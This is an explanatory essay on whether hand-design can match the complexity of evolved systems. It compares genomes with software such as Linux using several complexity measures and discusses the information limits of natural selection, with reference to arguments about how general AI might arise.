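# Can human engineers hand-design systems as complex as those produced by biological evolution?

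## The question and the argument behind it

Hand-design and search are two ways to make a complex system. In hand-design, people choose the parts and connections because they understand what each is for. In search, an automatic procedure generates variants and keeps those that score better. Bridges and computer programs come mostly from hand-design. Living things, including their brains, came from natural selection, a search that nobody set up.

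Whether engineers can design systems by hand that are as complex as those produced by natural selection is a question for biology and software engineering. It also matters to artificial intelligence (AI), because the clearest example of general intelligence (the ability to cope with a wide range of intellectual tasks) is the human mind, which evolved. Large software is among the most intricate things people write by hand, and it never seems to be free of mistakes. Some engineers and writers have concluded from these two facts that people will never manage to design a general intelligence and will have to find one by search.

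### Genomes, programs and trained models

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome consists of 23 pairs of chromosomes in the cell nucleus and a small chromosome in the mitochondria, according to *Genome*, a reference page of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). DNA is a chain built from four chemical bases (adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine), and its information lies in their order, according to NHGRI's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022). Picking one base out of four takes two yes-or-no answers, so each base carries at most two bits.

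Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. New variants come from mutations, which are random changes in DNA that are not directed toward a goal. Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Engineering is evolution*, cite the Luria–Delbrück experiment, whose results suggested that selection picks out mutations already present in the population and that organisms do not produce helpful mutations in response to a threat.

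Source code is the text that programmers write, which other software turns into instructions for the machine. A bug (also called a fault or defect) is a mistake in that text, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results when something triggers the bug. For example, a program might compute an average by dividing by the number of items in a list because its author forgot that a list can be empty. The program contains the bug from the start but fails only when someone supplies an empty list, perhaps years later. Until someone notices the mistake, it is called a latent bug.

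A learning algorithm is a procedure, usually written by people, that adjusts a model in response to data. The resulting model's behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that nobody wrote, so when the model goes wrong there may be no line of code for a programmer to correct.

### A scale from hand-design to search

Few things are produced by one method alone. Castle and colleagues, who engineer biological systems, place all design methods on one spectrum, which runs from an imaginary, all-knowing oracle that gets the design right on the first attempt to blind trial and error. They define a method's exploratory power as the number of variants it tests at once multiplied by the number of rounds it runs.

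Their worked example is a promoter, a short stretch of DNA that controls how often a cell reads a gene. A sequence of 100 bases has 4^100 possible versions, about 10^60, and no laboratory could test more than a speck of them. Prior knowledge makes up the difference: the more a designer already knows, the fewer trials the job takes. (Blind trial does sometimes work if a crude result will do. About a tenth of random 100-base sequences show some promoter activity.)

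A mechanical watch belongs close to the oracle's end. The watchmaker chooses each wheel and spring for a function they can state, though much of that knowledge came from earlier makers who tried things and kept what worked. An operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs other programs, lies a little further from that end. Programmers can explain why they wrote its code as they did, but they also depend on testing and users' complaints to learn what the whole system does.

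A bred wheat variety owes more to selection than to detailed design. The breeder decides what counts as a good plant, crosses promising parents and keeps seed from the best offspring, but doesn't need to know which DNA changes made those plants better.

The evolved circuit comes from an evolutionary algorithm. *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life* describes this kind of algorithm as one that starts from random candidates, scores them, alters and recombines the fittest, and repeats. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) applied one to a chip whose internal wiring a computer can reset. He wanted a circuit that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 of the chip's logic cells, with no clock and no outside components to time the signal. Many people thought this could not work.

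A string of 1,800 bits fixed the settings of those cells, which allows roughly 10^542 different circuits. The program began with 50 random strings, none of which could do the task. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how far the average output differed between the two pitches. Then it bred the next 50 strings from the higher-scoring ones, changing an average of two or three bits in each. Testing 50 circuits for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks. The experiment took two to three weeks, and Thompson worked on another project while it ran.

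The final circuit switched cleanly between the tones and used only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no connection that could affect the output, yet performance dropped when Thompson froze them. He suspected that they influenced the rest of the circuit through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a similar, later case. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs to oscillate steadily, and got a radio receiver.

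Even here, Thompson designed a good deal by hand. He chose the task, the encoding and the score. His earlier experiments failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so small improvements earned no credit.

A neural network is harder to place. It consists of simple, connected arithmetic units, with parameters that set how strongly each unit influences the next. People choose the number of layers, the learning algorithm and the data. Training then repeatedly shows the network examples, measures its error and calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce that error. Unlike random mutations, these adjustments are calculated, and there is usually one network instead of a population. Training still keeps what scores better, so it counts as search in the broad sense. The computer scientist Danny Hillis, in an interview for Web of Stories, said of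 a program that plays the board game Go that somebody had fiddled with the layers and the number of examples, and learning did the rest. It makes sense to place the learning algorithm near the operating system and the trained model near the evolved circuit.

### The argument in four premises

1. Evolved systems are more complex than anything engineers have hand-designed.
2. Bugs in large software show that hand-design is near its limit.
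3. General intelligence needs complexity of the evolved kind.
4. Search can supply that complexity at an affordable cost.

Conclusion: people will find general intelligence by search and will not design it.

Premise 1 concerns only the past. Engineers have eventually matched many things they at first failed to match, so the argument needs premise 2 to support a prediction. Premise 3 connects the first two premises to intelligence, but only if "complex" means the same thing there as in premise 1. If it means the number of interacting parts in one premise and the length of the instructions in the other, the two claims are unrelated. Without premise 4, the first three premises support a more pessimistic conclusion, that neither method will produce a general intelligence.

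The conclusion also depends on what "design" means. If training a neural network counts as search, then search already produces the leading AI systems, and the remaining dispute is about where the learning algorithm comes from.

### From Turing to Bach

The pieces of the argument come from different people over more than half a century, most of whom held only some of them. Turing (1950), in the paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", asked how one might program a computer to do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts questions to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned to the low end and thought that 10^9 digits would be enough for the game, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He himself produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty workers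 might therefore finish in fifty years:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

The calculation assumes work every day, and Turing added the condition that none of the work was thrown away. He objected to the plan because of the labour involved, and said that a quicker method seemed desirable. He did not claim that such a program would be beyond human understanding.

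The quicker method was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. Turing guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the mechanism might be easy to program. He expected that nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, and that one would have to build a version, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

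Turing expected the process to run faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter could judge it sooner. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because if he can trace a weakness to its cause, he can probably think of a change that would fix it. This puts the child machine somewhere in the middle of the scale above. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

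Software engineers came to the question through problems in their own work. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, held that programs had become too complex to specify accurately in advance or to build without faults. He pointed to the brain, which he described as "grown, not built". By growing he meant that programmers should first get an empty skeleton of the program running and then fill it in piece by piece. People would still choose every piece, so he was not arguing for search.

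Hillis did mean search. In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Hillis names engineering and evolution as the only known ways to make extremely complicated things, and says that evolution will make the more complex ones. Kelly states premise 2 almost word for word when he writes that people have already built machines as complicated as "unassisted engineering" permits.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson drew the contrast most sharply, in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). He argued that designed systems are predictable and efficient, and that engineers can reuse their parts elsewhere because they understand them. But designed systems also break easily and have solved only simple problems (he notes that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome). Evolved systems are robust and well adapted to their surroundings, but they suffer from what he calls "subsystem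 inscrutability", meaning that someone can understand perfectly how the search ran and still not know how its product works. This makes it hard to improve the product's internals or reuse its parts in another system. He therefore saw design and evolution as diverging paths that are hard to combine, whereas Castle and colleagues later placed them on one spectrum. Under the longer version on his blog, *the dichotomy of design and evolution* (2006), he quoted Hillis's prediction that people will not engineer an artificial intelligence but will set up the conditions for one to emerge, which is nearly the argument's full conclusion.

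In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, the software tester James Bach (2007) responded to predictions that machines would soon surpass people and go on to improve themselves. He argued that more complex technology is more prone to breakdown. In his view, an interesting AI could only emerge from a large network of neuron-like parts, and growing it would be delicate and buggy, as software development is. A program able to take over from humanity, he said, would need a still more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, and so on without end. He called this obstacle the Complexity Barrier and predicted that the resources needed to get past it would approach infinity.

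### Who would deny which premise

Bach accepts something close to the first three premises and denies the fourth. He objects to letting nature and data do the assembling because evolution works that way too, and it is slow and its products are full of bugs. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has a related doubt. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he observes that evolution has always been very slow, perhaps because exploring the variations of a vast causal system takes that long. Some adaptation is fast, but in his examples whatever changes fast cannot change much. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug, but they would still need a very long time to turn into owls. Kelly, despite his enthusiasm, raised the same worry with Tom Ray, who evolved small programs inside a computer. Ray answered that he worried too, but that a generation of his programs lasted a fraction of a second.

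Turing's suggestion that a child's brain has little mechanism in it conflicts with premise 3. If he is right, people could write that mechanism by hand and let education produce most of the adult mind. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the analogy with evolution for a similar reason. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves.

In a comment on Bach's post, a tester and programmer who signed as Andrew objected to Premise 2. He pointed out that airliners are more complex than they were in the 1950s but crash less often, and that a technology need not be free of bugs to work. Bach replied that making flying safer took a huge investment, part of it in ways to reduce complexity. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make errors or because of something in the nature of software, and left the question open. He thought the predictions of superhuman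 machines depended on the answer.

Most of these writers took the remaining premise, premise 1, for granted. Anyone who measures complexity by size can deny it outright, starting from Jurvetson's aside about Word. But size may be a poor measure. NHGRI finds it puzzling that genome size does not consistently correlate with an organism's complexity.

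## Measuring complexity in organisms and in software

Premise 1 holds that evolved systems are more complex than anything engineers have designed by hand. Testing this requires a measure of complexity, and researchers have never agreed on one. Hazen and colleagues' *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) compares a fertilised egg, a living adult and a dead adult. All three contain a genome from which the organism could grow, but only the adults have an elaborate anatomy, and only the living one shows behaviour. Which is the most complex depends on whether one measures information, structure or behaviour.

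Four measures are useful for comparing organisms with machines: description length, the number of parts (and of kinds of part), the number of connections, and functional information. They give different results, so two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about premise 1 if they use different measures.

### Description length

The description length of an object is the size in bits of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild it. Its other name is Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who based a theory of randomness on it in the 1960s. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the standard definition for a string of symbols s:

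K_T(s) = min { |p| : T(p) = s }

T is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of a program p. So K is the length of the shortest program that makes T print s. The letters "AT" repeated a million times have a very short description length, because a one-line program prints them.

Random noise scores highest on this scale. Suppose someone tosses a coin n times and writes down the results as ones and zeros. A program can always store the whole string and print it, which takes about n bits. Any shorter program has to exploit a pattern in the string, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves by counting that very few strings have such a pattern. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter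 than itself. For c = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024.

Measured by description length, a gigabyte of radio static is more complex than a gigabyte of working software. A high description length means that an object is hard to predict, whether or not it does anything useful.

K is also difficult to use in practice. No program can compute it for every string, so people can only find upper bounds, usually by compressing a file and measuring its new size. K also depends on the choice of T. Switching from one universal computer to another provably changes K by no more than a fixed constant, but according to the 2012 paper, this constant can be arbitrarily large. An engineer could abuse this freedom by building a machine that plays Tetris whenever it receives an empty file, then claiming that Tetris has a description length of zero. An honest comparison either uses a simple machine or adds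 the length of the machine's own description to the total.

### Parts, kinds of part and connections

Counting parts seems more straightforward, but the total depends on how finely the parts are divided, and a rivet counts as much as a flight computer. Boeing counts six million parts in a 747 airliner, half of them fasteners. An adult human has about 30 trillion cells, and each cell contains billions of protein molecules, which are parts too.

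Counting kinds of parts, rather than every part, avoids counting repeated parts such as rivets more than once, but the result depends on how finely the counter sorts them. Textbooks list a few hundred types of human cell, while surveys of gene activity in single cells distinguish thousands. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has about 89,000 source files, but nobody has shown that a file is comparable to a gene.

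Unlike both of these counts, the number of connections distinguishes a working chip from a box of loose transistors, which has as many parts of the same kinds but computes nothing. In software, a connection might be one routine calling another or using data that another routine produced. Connections are harder to count than parts, and a high count can simply mean that the system is poorly organized.

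### Functional information

Hazen and colleagues wanted a measure that takes account of what a system does. They adopted one that the biochemist Jack Szostak had introduced for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. To use it, choose a function and a level of performance E. Consider every possible arrangement of the system's parts, and let F(E) be the fraction of them that perform the function at least that well. The functional information is

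I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

If half of all arrangements work, the functional information is one bit, and each further halving of that fraction adds another bit. An arrangement that does nothing scores zero because every arrangement does at least as well, so this measure avoids the problem with random noise.

Their example is a ten-letter message that has to send a fire brigade to the right street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible messages would work, so the functional information is log₂(26^10 / 1,000), or about 37 bits (the chapter gives 36). If only one message worked, the functional information would be 47 bits, the most that ten letters can hold.

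Functional information can be far smaller than description length. Castle and colleagues noted that about a tenth of random 100-base DNA sequences show some promoter activity. Crude promoter activity therefore takes only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of functional information, while writing out one of those sequences takes 200 bits. Hazen and colleagues found a similar gap in Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They generated millions of random programs from a set of 26 instructions. Among programs of around 100 lines, roughly one in a thousand could carry out at least one logical or arithmetic operation. This ability therefore takes about ten bits of functional information, while writing out one of the programs takes about 470 bits.

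Better performance requires more information. Carothers and colleagues studied RNA strands that bind to a small molecule called GTP and found that strands that bound ten times as tightly were about a thousand times rarer, a difference of about ten bits.

This is the measure that best fits what people seem to mean when they admire an organism's complexity. Unfortunately, nobody can calculate it for an organism. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, argue that it applies to computer code as much as to living things, but they concede that the calculation isn't feasible for most complex evolving systems. One would need to know how every possible arrangement performs. Even with a working example in hand, there is generally no way to tell how many other solutions exist. (Avida has a five-line program for subtraction and also an unrelated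 ten-line one.)

The answer also changes with the function and the surroundings. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* makes a similar point about the information in genomes, using *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a respiratory illness. Its genome contains nearly a million bases' worth of information in nasal passages but close to none almost everywhere else, because the bacterium can't survive there.

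### Genomes and programs in bytes

That leaves description length as the only measure that gives numbers for both genomes and programs. A byte is eight bits, enough for four DNA bases at two bits each. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million bases, and one copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion:

4.6 million × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.15 million bytes (1.15 MB)

3.1 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes (775 MB)

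Much of the human genome probably has no effect on the organism. An onion's genome is about five times as large, yet few people think an onion needs five times as many instructions. This comparison should therefore count only the functional genome, the part that natural selection maintains. Biologists estimate its size by comparing the genomes of related species. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so the positions where they occur change more slowly than the rest. Most of these estimates fall between 5 and 15 per cent of the genome. At 10 per cent, the functional part of the 775 MB human genome is about 78 MB.

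In 2012 ENCODE, an international survey of human DNA, produced a much higher figure of 80 per cent. It counted every stretch with some biochemical activity, such as one that a protein sticks to, whether or not the person would be worse off without it. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* proposes a stricter test, in which a sequence counts as information only if it affects how well the organism does in its environment, and the rest is random code. The lower estimates are closer to that standard, which is the right one for an argument about what selection has built.

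Even this test has problems in practice. Adami and Cerf developed a related measure, physical complexity, which is the information a genome contains about its environment. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that this measure may also pick up mutation patterns that prevail in a particular environment but were not produced by selection.

Another reason the 78 MB is an upper bound is that a functional base often carries less than two bits. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three bases. The 64 possible groups specify only 20 standard amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), so many single-base changes have no effect on the protein.

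The blogger sk ran several counting tools on a June 2026 test version of the Linux kernel (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*). It had 43.2 million lines, of which about 32.4 million were code and the rest mostly comments and blank lines. The files totaled 1.6 GB. Source code is repetitive, so it compresses well. A compressed archive of the slightly older version 7.0, which Onyxl posted as *linux-7.0.tar.xz*, is 157 MB.

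| Object | Size |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* genome | 1.15 MB |
| Functional human genome, one copy | about 78 MB |
| Linux 7.0 source, compressed | 157 MB |
| Whole human genome, one copy | 775 MB |
| Linux 7.2 test version, source as written | 1.6 GB |

On these figures Linux is about twice the size of the functional human genome, but a lot of Linux is irrelevant to any one computer. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* reports about 4.5 million lines of code for different families of processor, of which an ordinary PC needs less than half a million. The driver for AMD's graphics chips, as sk found, takes up another 6.35 million lines, some of them lists of hardware settings that a program generated. For a PC without an AMD graphics chip, those two items alone account for roughly ten million surplus lines. (Then again, a liver cell doesn't use everything in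 the genome either.)

A factor of two means little when both figures are upper bounds and the machines that read the instructions are so different. Still, the figures show that a human genome does not hold vastly more instructions than the largest software people have written.

### Malmesbury's thesis

The biology blogger Malmesbury (2025) argues that people routinely design things more complex than a butterfly, a bacterium or a brain, and that engineers can't build a butterfly because it is too simple. He measures complexity by description length. He puts the human genome at 1.55 GB, or 155 MB counting only the functional tenth, and Microsoft Word at 2.1 GB.

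Malmesbury is still struck by how much organisms do with so few instructions. *E. coli* swims towards food with a tiny motor, repairs its own envelope and copies itself, all from a genome that would fit on a floppy disk. A human kidney contains about a million filtering units called nephrons. Malmesbury sees nothing superhuman in how a nephron works, and engineers can build plants that treat waste water. But every nephron assembles itself, starting from a single fertilised cell, and the instructions for the entire body take up less than a quarter of a CD-ROM. He doubts that the regulatory paperwork for a water treatment plant would fit on a CD-ROM. He attributes the compactness of genomes to natural selection, which limits how much information they can keep.

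His best example is *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that needs oxygen. An engineer who wanted a small robot to find oxygen would probably fit sensors on opposite sides, compare their readings and drive a propeller. A colony of *B. subtilis* can reach oxygen by growing, without separate sensors or a motor. Its cells twist as they grow, and when they starve they form long, tangled filaments. A filament caught at both ends can't rotate, so as it keeps growing the strain makes it buckle outwards into a kind of tentacle. Cells with more oxygen grow faster, so most of the tentacles extend towards the oxygen. The example is a little one-sided, though, because *B. subtilis* also has swimming cells with a protein that senses oxygen and helps to steer them, which is closer to the engineer's design.

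Malmesbury's numbers need correcting on both sides. His figure for humans counts both copies of the genome, one from each parent. The copies differ at only about one base in a thousand, so describing the second takes just a few more megabytes once the first is known. This correction reduces his 155 MB to about 78 MB, which strengthens his case.

The figure for Word is much weaker evidence. An installed office program includes images, fonts, templates and several copies of the same code, and its makers have little reason to save disk space. In the early 1990s Word came on about ten floppy disks, or some 14 MB. That is less than a fifth the size of the functional human genome, and people wrote letters and books with it. Word takes up 2.1 GB now mostly because storage has become cheap. Linux is a better example for his purpose, since its compressed source has far less padding. That source is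 also about two and a half times the size of a monarch butterfly's entire genome, which has roughly 250 million bases (62 MB).

Programmers can write very compact software. The 2004 shooting game .kkrieger fits its levels, monsters, textures and music into less than 100 kB by computing most of them when it starts. It relies on Windows and its graphics libraries, though, as a genome relies on a cell.

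In MIT Technology Review, Jurvetson had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Malmesbury's, taking Word's size as a sign of design's weakness. The two views are compatible. Malmesbury is right that people write long instructions all the time and that doing so is no great achievement. But a team that can write Linux could not necessarily design a butterfly. If he is right about how organisms economise, the difficulty is in finding a short set of instructions that works rather than in writing enough of them, and premise 1 did not address how to find such a set.

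### The recipe and the grown organism

Many readers object to all such comparisons because a genome is a recipe. This argument contains two objections, which have different answers. The first is that a genome does nothing until a living cell reads it, and the second is that the organism that grows from it has far more detail than the genome does.

Measuring an organism's complexity by its genome alone leaves out information in the cell that reads the genome. Lizard DNA in a human egg would almost certainly not produce a lizard, so some of the information needed to make a lizard must be in the lizard's egg. But a genome contains the instructions for nearly all the proteins that read it. The egg supplies the first working set of these proteins, much as a programmer needs an existing compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) to build the next version. Nobody has measured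 how much information the egg adds. Malmesbury guesses that it isn't much, because selection acts far more readily on DNA than on the rest of the cell.

Software needs a reader too. Linux is useless without a compiler and a processor, and the sizes above include neither. In principle the processor needn't add much, since engineers have built working ones from a couple of thousand logic gates, which could be described in around 10 kB, though a real PC is far more elaborate. Leaving out the reader for both organisms and software makes the comparison rough, but it doesn't obviously favour either.

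The other objection is that growth seems to add complexity, because a body contains enormous detail that appears nowhere in the genome as a blueprint. But chemistry alone can't supply a design. The video game Minecraft, for example, generates intricate landscapes from a starting number called a seed. If a player wants one particular arrangement of blocks at one particular spot, and specifying it takes 100 bits, the player would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find it. Similarly, protein folding is very hard to simulate, but random DNA gives random proteins that mostly fold into nothing useful. If an animal reliably grows a specific and useful structure, and neither the egg nor the environment supplies the specification, it has to be in the genome.

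Chance and experience are different, because they do add information. Identical twins have nearly the same genome and very similar faces, but not the same memories. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by something like 100 trillion synapses (the junctions through which one neuron influences another). Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. A plain list of where each synapse leads would therefore need

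10^14 × 37 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 bytes

or about 460 terabytes. That is nearly six million times the size of the functional genome, so the genome can't specify the wiring connection by connection. The list is only an upper bound, since most connections are local and a cleverer format would shorten it. Even so, the description length of one particular adult is probably far beyond that of Linux.

Much of this detail comes from accidents of growth and from what the person has seen and done, not from natural selection. If it counts towards the complexity of evolved things, then the files on a computer should count towards the complexity of designed ones, even though no engineer designed their contents. A large data centre stores far more than 460 terabytes of such files.

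### Synapses and transistors

The most impressive count of parts is the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, a large chip from 2024 for training and running AI models, has 208 billion transistors. The brain has nearly 500 times as many synapses. The WSE-3 from Cerebras, probably the largest chip on the market, takes up most of a silicon wafer and has 4 trillion transistors, but the brain has 25 times as many synapses. Large data centres, however, house many thousands of Blackwells, and about 500 of them contain as many transistors as a brain has synapses.

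A synapse isn't equivalent to a transistor, because its strength varies and changes with use, and imitating one electronically can take many transistors. Brains outdo chips most clearly in the density of their connections. The average neuron has over a thousand synapses, whereas a transistor has three or four terminals and a typical logic gate feeds only a handful of others.

Repetition inflates both counts. Much of a modern chip is memory, and a common type of on-chip memory uses the same group of six transistors for every bit it stores. An engineer designs the group once and specifies how many copies the software should place. Going from one copy to a million adds only a layout rule and about 20 bits to the description, because 2^20 is about a million. Brains are repetitive too. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and nearly all of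 those are of one small type called granule cells. The copies aren't identical, and experience adjusts their connections, but the genome doesn't need a separate instruction for each granule cell, just as it doesn't need one for each nephron.

Premise 1 is therefore true under some measures and false or untestable under others:

| Measure | Evolved | Hand-designed | Is the evolved system more complex? |
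|---|---|---|---|
| Description length of the instructions | Functional human genome: about 78 MB | Linux source, compressed: 157 MB | Probably not, but the gap is small and both figures are upper bounds |
| Description length of the finished thing | Wiring of one adult brain: up to about 460 TB | Linux source: as above | Yes, but much of the detail comes from chance and learning |
| Number of parts | About 100 trillion synapses | 208 billion to 4 trillion transistors on one chip | Yes against one chip; no against a large data centre, unless molecules count as parts |
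| Kinds of part | About 20,000 protein-coding genes | About 89,000 source files in Linux | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as a kind |
| Number of connections | Over 1,000 synapses per neuron on average | A handful per logic gate | Yes for each part; a large data centre may still have more in total |
| Functional information | Nobody can calculate it | Nobody can calculate it | Unknown |

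## What natural selection can build and what limits it

Population geneticists have calculated how fast selection can add useful information to a genome and how much of that information can survive mutation. These limits matter for premise 1 because they cap the complexity of an organism's genetic instructions. They also matter for premise 4 because any other search that copies and culls variants faces similar limits.

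### How selection adds information

Suppose that a gene comes in 1,000 equally common variants and only the fittest 125 leave offspring. Picking out one variant took about ten bits before selection (log₂ 1,000) and takes about seven afterwards (log₂ 125), so selection has removed three bits of uncertainty. In general, keeping the fittest fraction P of all variants gains at most

−log₂ P bits

Keeping the best half of a population gains one bit of information, and keeping the best thousandth gains about ten. The formula is the same as for functional information, but it uses the fraction that survives instead of the fraction of arrangements that work.

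The real gain is usually smaller, because many deaths are bad luck. A pair of cod can produce a million eggs, of which two on average survive to replace their parents. If genes alone determined which two survived, each generation would gain about 19 bits, but other fish eat most of the eggs regardless of their genes. The maximum gain is lower for slow breeders. If two of a couple's four children survive to adulthood, the gain is at most one bit.

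The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that replacing one gene variant with a better one requires a certain number of deaths in a population. This number does not depend on the strength of selection, because under stronger selection more individuals die per generation, but for fewer generations. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Motoo Kimura pointed out that this number exactly equals the information gained.

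*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) used this link to estimate how much information animals had gained since the start of the Cambrian, when most of the main animal groups first appear as fossils. Kimura put the substitution load, the fitness lost while selection replaces gene variants, at 0.199 per generation, which converts to about 0.29 bits. Over the 500 million years he assumed, this gives roughly 10^8 bits, or 12.5 MB, about a sixth of the functional human genome.

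Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that is up to N times higher than Kimura's figure, where N is the population size. A new generation of N individuals needs N draws from the pool of parents, and selection can bias every draw. If selection is so strong that only one individual in 100 reproduces, all the draws pick the same parent, and the population gains 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) from 6.6 bits of selection. When selection is weak, each draw is only slightly biased, but the biases add up, and the same total amount of selection can yield up to N times as many bits.

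With an effective population of 10,000 and small differences in fitness, the limit derived by Hledík and colleagues allows about 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could accumulate information equal to a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions can undo earlier gains. Still, lack of time is a weaker objection to a complex genome than one would infer from Kimura's number.

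### How mutation removes it

Imagine a chain letter that people copy out by hand. It has L characters, and a copyist gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L. If people copy the letter T times before it goes in the bin, they can expect at least one perfect copy only if

T(1 − u)^L ≥ 1

Taking logarithms gives the longest letter that can last:

L ≤ ln T ÷ −ln(1 − u)

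For ten copies and an error rate of 1 per cent, the maximum length is 2.303 ÷ 0.01005, or about 229 characters. A longer letter will usually lose its original wording, and a reader who receives a garbled copy cannot restore it.

Making more copies doesn't help much. A hundred copies instead of ten raise the limit only to 458 characters, because doubling the length requires squaring the number of copies. Greater accuracy helps far more. If the copyists make one error per thousand characters, ten copies can sustain about 2,300 characters. The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit of this kind in 1971, when he asked how much information early life could have maintained with its crude copying.

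The calculation assumes that every error matters, so L should count only the functional part of a genome. Even then, humans seem to break the rule. A child has roughly 60 to 70 new mutations, about six of them in the functional tenth of the genome. The chance that a child has no new mutations in that tenth is about e^−6, or one in 400, so a couple would need about 400 children to expect one such child.

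People have not died out, partly because many changes to functional DNA do little harm, and partly because of sex. Anyone who copies a chain letter passes on all its errors, but a child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so some children inherit fewer flaws than either parent has. This shuffling makes a large difference to the limit. As Hledík and colleagues report, Chris Watkins showed that a population without it can maintain only on the order of ln(N)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate, however many deaths are allowed. His formula is close to the chain letter's, which is about ln(T)/u when u is small. Nobody has found the corresponding maximum for sexual populations.

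### The drift barrier

Accurate copying is valuable, but selection hasn't made it almost perfect. One explanation is genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is. Some individuals leave more offspring by luck, and in a small population luck can spread a useless variant to everyone or eliminate a useful one. Selection has little effect on an advantage smaller than about 1/Nₑ, a threshold called the drift barrier. Nₑ is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one.

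The effective population size (Nₑ) of humans is often put at around 10,000, far below the number of people alive, because it reflects much smaller populations in the past. Chance therefore almost entirely determines whether a mutation with an advantage of one part in a million spreads in humans. In *E. coli*, whose Nₑ is in the hundreds of millions, the same advantage is easily large enough for selection to act on.

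Improvements in copying accuracy eventually run into this barrier. Halving the error rate saves 5 per cent of offspring when copying errors ruin one in ten, but only 0.005 per cent when they ruin one in 10,000, which is too small a benefit for selection to favour effectively in a population of 10,000. The benefit is especially small in a sexual species, because a gene that causes extra mutations is soon inherited separately from most of them. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports an estimate by the evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch that selection against such a gene is only about as strong as the harm done by the extra mutations it causes in one generation.

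Larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates, and they generally do. *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (Sung, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in 14 species for mutations that insert or delete DNA. Mutation rates per base in vertebrates are 100 to 1,000 times those in single-celled organisms with complex cells, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, though it is less clear that the theory explains the differences among vertebrates.

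A more basic objection comes from *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*. It finds that observed mutation rates are substantially higher than the estimated drift barriers in every species examined, and more than 3,000 times higher in baker's yeast. If those estimates are right, something other than drift keeps yeast's mutation rate up. Drift does weaken selection on small advantages, but it may not set mutation rates.

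Selection can still raise fitness when the effect of each variant falls below the barrier. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites in their genomes, each of which could hold a good or a bad variant. A good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent, less than the 2.5 per cent (1/N) that selection would be expected to need. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits at each site, which corresponds to a good variant being there about two-thirds of the time instead of half. But over all the sites this came to 88 bits, and the organisms were far fitter than ones with random genomes would have been.

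Hledík and colleagues note that in typical populations, their theoretical limit on how much information selection can maintain is far larger than the genome. This is a problem for the idea that organisms have short instructions because selection can't maintain longer ones. But strong selection and interactions between genes would lower the real limit by an unknown amount.

### Useful steps and second-hand parts

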